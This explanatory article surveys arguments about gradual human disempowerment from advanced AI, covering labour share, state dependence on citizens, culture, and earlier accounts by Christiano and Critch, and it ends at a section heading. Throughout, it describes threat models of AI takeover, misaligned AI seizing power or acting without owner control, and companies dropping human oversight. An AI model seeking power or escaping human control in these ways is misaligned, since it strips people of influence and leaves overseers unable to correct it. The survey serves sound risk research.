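# Human disempowerment in long-run AI scenarios and the arguments for and against pessimism

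## What it means for humanity to lose influence

Human disempowerment is the state in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This definition comes from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, as quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The idea comes from research on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might affect society in the long run, and it covers more than machines turning on their makers. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a slower possibility, which they called gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in work, culture and government, and people's influence over those institutions weakens without any coordinated seizure of power.

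Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. They might live longer and eat better than anyone alive today and still have no meaningful influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, because it could happen to a species that is alive and prosperous. The paper counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if authority over important matters passes to AI, human agency erodes, and the realistic means of getting it back then disappear. Delegation alone is not enough. A government that lets AI run its tax office keeps its influence for as long as it can overrule the system, replace it or change the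 law.

### Influence, work and welfare

Losing influence is different from losing a job or being badly off. A retired shareholder does no work, but she still has influence through her claim on a company's profits, her voice at its meetings and her vote in elections, which counts as much as anyone's. A well-kept pet has food, warmth and a vet, but no influence over whether its owner moves abroad. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a future citizen would be more like the shareholder or the pet.

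To say more exactly what the pet lacks, Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. They exclude foregone conclusions because someone who only wants what was going to happen anyway controls nothing. On their account, control requires four things, any of which can fail: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and helpers whose goals roughly match one's own.

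Under Chin and colleagues' broad definition of loss of control, control comes in levels, so a person can lose it over small things and keep it over large ones. People can also lose control without AI gaining any, if there is enough disruption. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, which makes it a poor warning sign of anything happening to humanity as a whole.

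The word "disempowerment" is also used in a narrower sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies it in real conversations between people and AI systems, and treats the kind described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive. The paper suggests a link between the two. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output drifts from what people working alone would have valued, important work will also drift from what those people would have valued.

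### Terms from computing and economics

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. Compute is the computing power developers use to train and run these systems, and whoever owns the chips decides what a large part of the AI workforce does.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Writers on disempowerment also apply the word to institutions, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it serves the people who live in it. But "what people want" is ambiguous. *Also very rough response*, a comment in an online exchange about gradual disempowerment, distinguishes a modest meaning of alignment, in which a system does what its developer wants and approves of, from a very demanding one, in which it does what humanity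 as a whole would want after fuller reflection. An AI system could be aligned in the first sense but not the second.

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for human work, including self-employment. The capital share is the part that goes to owners as profit, rent or interest. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the labour share at about 55% today and predicts that it will fall as AI automates work. It adds that capital is in far fewer hands than labour, so a shift of income from labour to capital takes economic power away from most people.

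An example with invented numbers shows how this connects to the two degrees of disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers get 55. Automation then multiplies output by six, while the labour share drops to 10%. Workers now get 60 of the 600 units, slightly more than before. If the labour share drops to 5% instead, they get 30 and are poorer than before, even though the country is much richer. Whether they have also lost influence depends on what else they have, such as company shares, votes or a claim on tax revenue.

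*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the state of the technology in February 2026. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, and at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. The same systems still made mistakes on tasks like counting the objects in a picture. By December 2026 those figures were badly out of date. AI had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people used AI.

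### Three outcomes that the debate confuses

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, opens with three ways AI could disempower humanity. A group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else. The spread of AI might make the world so complex that people can no longer understand or steer it. Or AI systems might take power themselves. These scenarios have different outcomes, and each requires different things to go wrong.

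AI takeover means that AI systems seize control against the will of the people they are supposed to serve. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes it in three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. In his account of a coup by people using AI, the first step is the same, but a small group controls the AI and the AI seizes power for that group.

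Takeover requires disobedient AI, but power concentration, in which a small group gains control and the rest lose it, can happen with obedient AI, and the obedience even helps. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on the subject, points out that today's dictators still depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose army and administration consist of loyal machines does not face that risk.

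A coup isn't enough for the extreme version, though. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that shares its title with the LessWrong post, defines that version as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. No institution has that much control today, not even the most powerful government, so capturing one would still fall far short. The article therefore adds two other forces: wealth so large that its owners can bypass existing institutions, and damage to everyone else's ability to see what is happening and organise against it.

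In the remaining outcome, everyone loses influence, including presidents and chief executives. This requires less of the AI than a takeover does, because no system has to plot anything, but more has to go wrong in society. Competition has to push institutions into relying on AI, the institutions have to drift away from what people want, and the people at the top have to be unable to stop this even though they are losing influence too.

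Davidson doubts that last requirement. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* he argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. He thinks scenarios in which everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misalignment or extreme power concentration. This is a guess from notes he calls very rough, which he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. The comment on two meanings of alignment is a reply to him. If alignment means only that AI does what its developer wants, the commenter thinks some versions are still convincing without misalignment or rule by a few. If it means that AI serves humanity's considered wishes, Davidson is right, but he has assumed away most of the problem.

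The speed of these outcomes is an unreliable guide to who ends up in control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, contrasts them with the sudden takeovers of earlier writing on AI risk, but a gradual process can also concentrate power in a few people. In an invented story from 80,000 Hours that runs from 2029 to 2035, the executives of two AI companies gradually come to dominate the council that oversees American AI, because their systems draft most of its proposals and filter what its other members learn. They could seize control outright but have no need to. By the end of the story, a handful of people are more powerful than anyone in history.

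### Why takeover and disempowerment can come apart

Bales's main question is whether AI gaining power would mean people losing it. The quick argument that it would is that AI systems will acquire power, and one party's power is another's loss, so humans will lose out. He thinks this argument conflates power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, with power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things.

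Illegitimate power over others ("power-over") has a loser by definition, but people can gain the ability to achieve their goals ("power-to") without anyone losing. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect AI to seek power-to, but the argument concludes that it will seek power-over.

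Better arguments exist, and to assess them Bales separates three things that could happen to people:

- Domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. Not all power-over counts: a basketball coach who directs the team with its consent, and for its good, doesn't dominate it.
- Incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
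- Disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

AI systems might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that this requires AI to fall into what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to overpower humans but not so strong that it would do the work better itself and have little to fear from them. The case is also most straightforward if force works better than trade, which isn't obvious when humans can retaliate, ally with other AI systems, or be paid.

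The other route is that AI systems might take resources people need without dominating them, whether or not people are useful or threatening to the systems. How bad this gets depends largely on how broad the systems' goals are. A system that must advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

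Some forms of disempowerment can occur without others. Bales imagines humanity flourishing on Earth and keeping most of its resources, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would govern themselves, unlike a pet, but would have no say in nearly everything that happens. He calls this disenfranchisement and leaves somewhat open whether it also counts as disempowerment. It does fit relative disempowerment, which therefore includes some futures that many people would happily accept.

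Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly readily if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and pursue unbounded goals, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. That conclusion concerns takeover, and disempowerment doesn't require takeover. His other two routes to it, rule by a group and a world too complex to steer, can occur without an AI system seizing power. He also sets aside the case in which many systems with modest goals each take a little power and the effects add up, because he thinks such interactions would need a separate paper. Gradual disempowerment largely involves cases his conclusion doesn't cover, so doubts about power-seeking superintelligence do little to settle whether it will happen.

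### Scenarios, views and open questions

Much of this debate relies on scenarios, which are detailed stories of a possible future, such as AI 2027 and AI 2040. A scenario can be a forecast, which its author thinks likely; a recommendation, which describes what people should do and may be quite unlikely; or a what-if, which only tries to show how something could happen. The 80,000 Hours story is a what-if, and its authors call it very stylised. Unlike a forecast, a what-if isn't undermined if events will probably go differently, but it also isn't evidence that anything is probable.

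Five views compete over where advanced AI leads:

- Institutions serve people only while they need them, so people who are no longer needed will lose their influence. This is the pessimists' view.
- People will keep doing paid work that matters, even alongside more capable AI.
- Owners and officials will stay in charge, and the danger is rule by a few.
- A handover, meaning a deliberate transfer of decisions from people to AI systems, is no loss if the AI is trustworthy. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* grants that some versions could look like a utopia.
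- Societies will notice what is happening and push back in time.

Some of these views are compatible, and Davidson has sympathy for the last three. Where they conflict, they differ mainly on three questions of fact. One is whether human work is still needed once AI can do nearly all of it. The second view holds only if it is. Another is whether governments serve people whose work and taxes they don't need. If they don't, the pessimists are right about most citizens, whatever happens to the owners. The third is whether people keep control of what they delegate. Both the hope of a safe handover and the expectation that owners and officials stay in charge depend on this.

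## The pessimists' case that institutions serve people only while they need them

A company pays its staff because it needs their work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. If machines could do all that work, companies and governments could still treat people well, but they would no longer have to. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an academic paper, gives the fullest version of this argument. David Duvenaud, a co-author, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic. The idea has since spread beyond specialists. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

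The argument consists of six claims:

1. People deal constantly with large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which they influence and which shape their future. At present these systems serve people's preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep the systems in line in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
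3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift at once, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps to the point where they can't secure their own survival. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe.

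In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this but thinks the opening claim is too generous to institutions. He thinks institutions often serve people terribly, and that societies have survived this because they have a lot of surplus to waste.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave clickbait as an existing, everyday example of bad incentives. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and the people who make it know what they are making, but a creator who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving every creator a perfectly obedient AI wouldn't solve this, because creators would still need the views.

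### Control that nobody has to exercise

Votes, purchases and strikes are forms of explicit control, in which people deliberately try to change what an institution does. Implicit control works without anyone trying to exert it. A government that closed every school would ruin its future workforce, so it has a reason to keep them open even if no parent protests. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen institutions operate without it.

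Explicit control also depends on implicit control more than it seems to. A strike works only if the employer needs the workers back, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have wages to withhold. Even an election result takes effect only because officials, police and soldiers act on it. If AI did the work of all these people, they could keep the same formal rights but have much less power to enforce them. Mowshowitz would add physical rebellion to the list, and he thinks the paper gives it too little attention. In his view, whatever influence ordinary people have comes largely from what they could do if pushed too far, including not turning up.

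Institutions can depend on people and still treat them badly, though. North Korea needs workers and soldiers, yet Duvenaud cites it as a country whose people have almost no say. Mowshowitz also accepts that many regimes have relied heavily on their people while serving them badly. Dependence seems to limit how bad the treatment gets. As Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

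The pessimists need a stronger claim than that, because citizens of rich democracies live far above the minimum. Duvenaud draws one from history. For most of the past, ordinary people had very little control over their rulers, and liberal democracy appeared only around the Industrial Revolution. He attributes its rise more to competition between states than to moral progress, because countries that educated and freed their citizens had better economies and stronger armies. If he is right, the gains of the last two or three centuries depend on people being useful. But other explanations also fit the timing, and rights that states granted because they needed people can last after that need ends.

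### The economy

People influence an economy as workers and as buyers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US gross domestic product (GDP) at about 60% and consumer spending at about 70%. The figures overlap because one measures how income is distributed and the other how it is spent, so a nurse's wages can count towards both. These two roles help explain why so much of the economy produces things people use, such as shoes, flats and haircuts.

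Pessimists also argue that people who lose their work could lose influence both as workers and as buyers. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, consumer spending shrinks too, and production shifts towards what the remaining buyers want. Those buyers might be wealthy shareholders, governments, or automated companies buying chips and electricity from each other. Large enough state payments would keep ordinary people's spending up, but their influence as buyers would then depend on politics.

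Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that push companies in this direction. The most familiar is competition, because a company whose AI makes better and faster decisions about prices, stock and investment takes customers from one that waits for a manager. Duvenaud expects this to change people's idea of responsible behaviour too. Once machines are better at surgery than surgeons, he says, putting a human in charge will look as irresponsible as letting a child operate on Take Your Kid to Work Day.

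AI systems are also easier to scale than human workers. Each new surgeon takes many years to train, but a company that has one trained AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow, spreading the cost of training over all of them.

The governance gap exists because the rules were written for a world in which people did the work. Employers have to follow laws on pay, hours and safety, and governments tax wages, but few comparable rules or taxes apply to software that does the same job. Mowshowitz would expect a sensible government to stop taxing most human labour at some point, but governments currently tax income from it heavily.

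The last pressure, disinvestment in human skills, can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. A student who expects AI to do a job by the time she graduates has less reason to train for it, and a university or employer has less reason to pay for the training. Duvenaud describes the investor's view as "no alpha in humans", where alpha is the financial term for above-market returns. The expectation is partly self-fulfilling, because people without the training are easier to replace.

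Economists usually reply that trade benefits even a party that is worse at everything, so there should always be some wage at which hiring a person makes sense. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the costs of dealing with people would cancel out the gains. He points out that few businesses would want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. Wiblin adds that a slow and error-prone person in a process built for machines could have negative value, because the machines would have to wait for her and then fix her mistakes.

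### A freight company that stops checking

A hypothetical logistics company shows how the pressures combine. It has annual revenue of $80 million and a 3% profit margin, so it makes $2.4 million a year. An AI system plans its routes and sets its prices, and 40 dispatchers approve every plan before it goes out. Each dispatcher costs $60,000 a year, so human approval costs $2.4 million, equal to the company's annual profit.

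Now the company's rivals, which have similar costs, lay off their dispatchers and pass the saving on to customers by cutting prices 3%. If the company matches the price cut but keeps its own dispatchers, it loses its entire profit.

The company gets rid of its dispatchers gradually. Management first stops requiring their approval for small loads, where a mistake costs little, and nothing goes wrong. Next, the dispatchers review only the plans that the AI marks as unusual. Then rivals' systems start negotiating with trucking firms overnight, and the company loses any contract that has to wait until morning, so it lets its AI sign contracts as well. The remaining dispatchers retire, and nobody has trained new ones. A manager who suspects that the AI is making a mistake no longer has a colleague who could tell her whether she is right.

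The board still meets and sees profit margins and on-time deliveries, both of which have improved. It has the legal right to bring back human approval, but doing so would mean rebuilding a department from nothing and then losing to competitors.

Throughout all this, the AI has followed its instructions and nobody has seized power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same pattern across society, in which each decision to delegate can be reasonable but the combined effect weakens the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course.

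The result depends on the invented numbers. The company keeps the dispatchers if they catch mistakes that would cost more than $2.4 million a year, or if customers will pay 3% extra for human approval. It also keeps them if the law requires human approval at every freight company and foreign rivals can't avoid the requirement. Competition removes people only where they cost more than they add and some rival is free to operate without them.

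### States

Governments depend on people for money, force and administration. Taxes on wages, and on what people buy with them, pay for much of what a modern state does, so a government that wrecks its citizens' livelihoods damages its own budget. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. The record of countries that depend on oil revenue is one test of this argument. Mowshowitz thinks the link between taxes and representation matters less than they suggest, since many people who pay little income tax can vote. He puts more weight on force, because even a dictator has to keep enough people alive and willing to produce and fight, and AI could replace them in both roles.

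Duvenaud goes further and suggests that citizens without work would become a burden on the state. If most people lived on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, the main way for a group to get richer would be to campaign for a larger payment. He imagines 30% or 40% of the population having the time and energy to do this, and thinks a state that let them all protest as effectively as people can today would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict protest. They would also have less reason to let people move around freely, because people would no longer need to get to work. Countries that kept their old freedoms would be at a disadvantage against countries that didn't.

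Wiblin found it odd that people would lose their political power because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud confirmed that he meant this. It is one of the more speculative parts of the case. Pensioners already have free time and often live largely on public money, and democracies have coped with them, although they are a minority and other people's work pays for them. Duvenaud also concedes that the contest over UBI needn't be zero-sum, since people could campaign together for a bigger total.

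He expects elected politicians to be of limited help. Many will gradually become go-betweens for their AI advisers, which may well make them better at representing voters for a while. Others will promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, then find in office that they have no workable way to do it. Voters would get angrier at each election but have no policy to vote for that any government could carry out.

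*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside institutions. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so officials bypass it. Each time they do, the institution gets worse at exercising judgement, which makes bypassing it look more sensible the next time. In the end people still have votes and formal authority, but nobody has the expertise or standing to contest what the AI decides. This resembles the freight company's story, except that a government office doesn't go bankrupt if it is slower than the office next door. The pressure on the office has to come from budgets, impatient voters or rival countries instead, and that pressure may be weaker.

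### Culture

Culture is the least familiar of the three systems. Wiblin called the discussion of it probably the most original part of the paper and also the hardest to understand, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing it. The argument starts from the idea that customs, stories and beliefs spread by copying, and that some spread more easily than others whether or not they are good for anyone.

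Until now, ideas have needed people to carry them. A belief that stops its followers from working, raising children or defending themselves tends to run out of followers. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. A crusade and an inquisition also contributed heavily to their disappearance, so the example is imperfect. This dependence on living, productive people limited how harmful an idea could be and still last, though it didn't make culture good.

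AI could loosen that limit in two ways. AI systems already write, compose and argue, and as they act more independently they will exchange ideas directly with each other. An idea could then spread and change among machines without having to keep any human community going. People also spend more and more time talking to AI. Wiblin guessed that it took up about half of his time in the office, so whatever views the systems pass on reach him and affect what he does.

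It is hard to judge how much difference this makes. Duvenaud thinks the old limit is already much weaker, partly because people are richer and can survive bad ideas, and partly because a single global culture leaves fewer separate groups to compete. He gets this worry from the economist Robin Hanson, who had it about human culture even without AI. People are also trying to steer what AI systems pass on. Duvenaud compares the struggle over how ChatGPT presents controversial subjects with earlier fights over Wikipedia. The winners of such a struggle have influence over culture, and they could easily be a small group.

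### Why losing one defence weakens the others

When one system has treated people badly, they have often used another to fix it. Industrial workers with little power over their employers campaigned for the vote and for labour laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would make this harder by weakening all the systems at once.

In the freight example, the former dispatchers might ask for a law that requires human approval. The freight companies are now more profitable and can spend more on lobbying and advertising against it. The dispatchers have less money and can no longer strike. The ministry, which uses AI to analyse policy, receives an accurate forecast that the law would raise freight prices by 3% and send business abroad. The public hears about the dispute mostly through AI systems that large companies run. The law could still pass, but each of these factors makes that less likely.

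Suppose people have three defences, economic, political and cultural, and each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the failure of one reliably brings down the others, the chance rises to 20%. These numbers are made up, but pessimists argue that the systems are interdependent, which would put the real situation closer to the second case.

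Duvenaud thinks people might notice that institutions were ceasing to serve them, but that noticing might not be enough. He says everyone could see the world wars coming, and that efforts to prevent them partly made things worse. Companies grow more bureaucratic with age even though everyone inside them knows it is happening. All the freight companies in a country might prefer to keep their dispatchers, but each would have to let them go once the others did. A government could solve that with an industry-wide rule if it could impose the rule on every competitor, but no government can do so when the competitors are countries. Mowshowitz asks how people who can't coordinate to pause the development of AI would coordinate to stop each other from using it, which he considers much harder.

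Duvenaud calls trustworthy AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. They could warn people early and help them organise. But he doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that is fully on their side. Hardly anyone thinks AI should help build bombs, but a government might also object to AI that helps organise a very effective protest against it. Officials might then have systems that do whatever they ask, while everyone else gets a restricted civilian version. He says that better coordination and stronger competition work against each other and that it isn't at all clear which will prevail in the long run, a much less pessimistic view than the paper's reputation suggests.

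### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related failure in *What failure looks like* (March 2019). It begins with some goals being easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Among other examples, Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and increasing a person's wealth on paper with increasing their effective control over resources.

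Machine learning widens the gap because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for the one that scores best. Christiano expects people's own reasoning about the future they want to become weaker by comparison, until optimisation for measurable goals determines where society goes. The freight company's board, for example, can see margins and punctuality, but has no figure for whether the company still does what its owners would want if they understood what it was doing.

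In the second half of the post, AI training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, which roughly means getting AI to try to do what its operators want. In the comments, he said his median outcome was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the slow phase could be short, with robots taking over perhaps a year later. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the slow phase was unstable anyway. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align AI better and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else.

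In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, moved the emphasis from measurement to competition. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "production web" that starts with software that helps managers and turns out to be able to replace them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other and, because human-run banks are too slow for them, switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have been harmed. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen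 that people need to live.

Critch tells the story three times with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand better reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Stopping one company or fixing one AI system would therefore achieve little while the competitive pressure remains.

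In Critch's story, unlike the freight example, the companies' true objectives are huge, opaque sets of parameters left over from the early boom in management software, and only loosely amount to maximising production. This sounds a lot like misaligned AI. A company whose systems did what its shareholders wanted would have no obvious reason to destroy the shareholders' drinking water, although it might well pollute other people's. The production web fits quite well with Davidson's suspicion that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misalignment.

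### The default even if alignment succeeds

Mowshowitz rejects that dependence outright. He divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI with its users and developers and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, in which AI is better than people at essentially everything, by a growing margin, and people somehow still have to stay in control. He regards gradual disempowerment, which could take only a few years, as the baseline outcome of Phase 2 and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

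This goes further than the paper, which calls the risk substantial, and much further than Christiano, who describes a gradual failure that happens only if alignment fails. In Mowshowitz's scenario, people would lose control even if everyone had a superintelligence that obeyed only them, because those who let their AI act freely would beat those who insisted on approving its decisions.

To reach this conclusion, Mowshowitz adds a seventh claim to the paper's six, that AI systems will increasingly run without direct control by any owner because that is more efficient. He thinks this needs stating because the economist Tyler Cowen, who was unconvinced by the paper, seemed to assume that humans would own all the AI and therefore control it. In Mowshowitz's view, someone who wants a result will give an AI the goal, let it gather resources and not interfere. People could prevent this only by coordinating,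 which he expects to be very difficult.

Part of Mowshowitz's case is a challenge to name a solution. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems isn't sufficient. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post disputed this and brought up corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it. Mowshowitz sees some promise in solving alignment first and then asking the aligned AI what to do, provided nobody has taken an irreversible step in the meantime. If that could work, successful alignment would considerably improve the odds in Phase 2, and the "default" outcome would be what happens if people don't use aligned AI to help prevent it.

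### Deductions, bets and the weakest step

Parts of the pessimists' case follow from their premises. Others are predictions that could turn out to be false.

| Step | Deduction or bet | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work | Bet | Technical progress, and whether buyers still prefer people for some jobs |
| Organisations that keep people involved lose to those that don't | Deduction where people cost more than they add and rivals can do without them; a bet for the whole economy | Profit margins, laws and foreign competition |
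| Once nobody needs people's work, that need no longer protects them | Deduction | Only the meaning of "need" |
| Votes, laws, customs and property don't protect them either | Bet | How institutions treat people they don't need |
| AI systems go from doing the work to controlling the resources | Bet | Whether owners can still collect and redirect what their AI earns |
| People can't get their influence back | Bet | Whether a realistic way back survives |

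Someone who gave each of the five bets an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had come true, would put the chance of all five coming true at about 33%. That figure leaves out other routes to disempowerment, such as a takeover halfway through.

The argument is weakest where it moves from AI doing the work to AI controlling the resources, and this gives those who expect owners to stay in charge their main objection. In the freight example, AI plans the routes, sets the prices and signs the contracts, but the profit still goes to the shareholders. They may not understand their company, but index fund investors don't understand most of the companies they own either, and they still get their dividends.

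Mowshowitz's seventh claim doesn't quite establish that control of resources would pass to AI, because an AI can make all of a company's decisions without having any right to its earnings. Owners would also have to give up their right to those earnings, lose the ability to enforce it, or gradually become unimportant next to something that grows faster.

The last of these could happen without any theft. Suppose two automated companies each earn 20% a year on their assets. One pays half of its earnings to its owners and grows by 10% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the first is almost 7 times its original size and the second is about 38 times. The companies that spend least on people end up with most of the economy, which is roughly what Duvenaud means when he warns of growth for growth's sake. But the second company still has owners, and if the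 law is still enforced, they can demand their money whenever they like.

Duvenaud doubts that the law would hold. He imagines a small remnant of humans who formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but produce and decide nothing. He likens this to being the useless head of state of a country one doesn't understand. He also compares it to the position of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and as far as he knows ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. His other historical example is kings, who went from absolute power to being figureheads.

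Both comparisons are much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. Aristocrats and monarchs lost most of their share of power, but many remained very comfortable. They also lost it to other people, who could own factories and sit in parliament. AI systems would first need somebody to let them hold property, or to hold it on their behalf.

Duvenaud uses scarcity to explain how relative loss becomes absolute loss. He expects life to improve for the average person in the short run, as most goods and services get cheaper and better, and this could last a long time. The danger comes once the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, perhaps land or energy, runs short. If a family's income triples but the price of the land it lives on rises tenfold, because data centre operators would pay that much for it, the family can afford more of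 almost everything except a place to live. Duvenaud pictures a household on an acre of land whose neighbours come to see it as criminally decadent, since the same sunlight and energy could run millions of virtual minds that they find more deserving.

He doesn't claim this has to happen. He told Wiblin that property rights are one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story, that keeping humans alive would be very cheap, and that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep "some small rent forever". A small rent could be a lot of money. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size and people kept 0.1% of the income, their total income would equal the whole world's today. He worries about how vulnerable they would be, since they would have no obvious way to defend that income if anyone decided to take it.

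Duvenaud still puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, meaning a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. The figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks the most likely future is some gradual loss of influence followed by an alignment failure or a faster takeover. It also depends heavily on his values, and he says it would be only 5% or 10% if he thought a future of flourishing, competing machines was good in itself. He calls himself an amateur on these questions and hopes historians, economists and sociologists will be annoyed enough to do the analysis better.

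## The view that people will keep doing paid work that matters

Pessimists expect AI to become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. Some economists agree with all or most of this but still expect people to have jobs. One reason they give is that AI will be too valuable elsewhere to use for everything it does well. Another is that customers will still want a human being. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the pessimists' prediction itself. They expect AI to spread slowly, with people moving into directing and checking it. These arguments are not fully compatible, and an economist who accepts one may reject another.

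### Why a worse worker still gets hired

Comparative advantage is the principle that a party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. The economics blogger Noah Smith applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which he reposted with clarifications in 2026. He uses a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals.

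With AI, the scarce resource is compute rather than the investor's time. In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. Having the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient produces the most value, $2,200 in total, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

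Comparative advantage keeps people in paid work only while there isn't enough compute for AI to do both their jobs and its more valuable ones. Some people expect compute to become almost free, but Smith argues that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more things, and so the most valuable uses of AI keep getting more valuable. In his view, no amount of abundance makes comparative advantage irrelevant.

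Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, uses history to support the same conclusion in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025). Low-skilled workers' incomes rose over three centuries, even as population growth, cities and better communications put them in competition with vast numbers of people who were better than them at every task. Machines also took over almost everything people did in 1800, yet by his account workers have received 50% to 60% of income for at least 200 years. Automation made goods cheaper, which left people with money to spend on other things, and it created new tasks.

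In a June 2026 discussion on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the economist Phil Trammell gave a reason to be careful with that record. He said that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. A factory may have hardly any workers, but people built its machines, mined the metal and shipped the parts. Across the whole supply chain, the capital share of American computers and electronics has stayed around 50%. Workers may have kept their share because every supply chain still needed them somewhere, and AGI would remove that need.

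### What the work would pay

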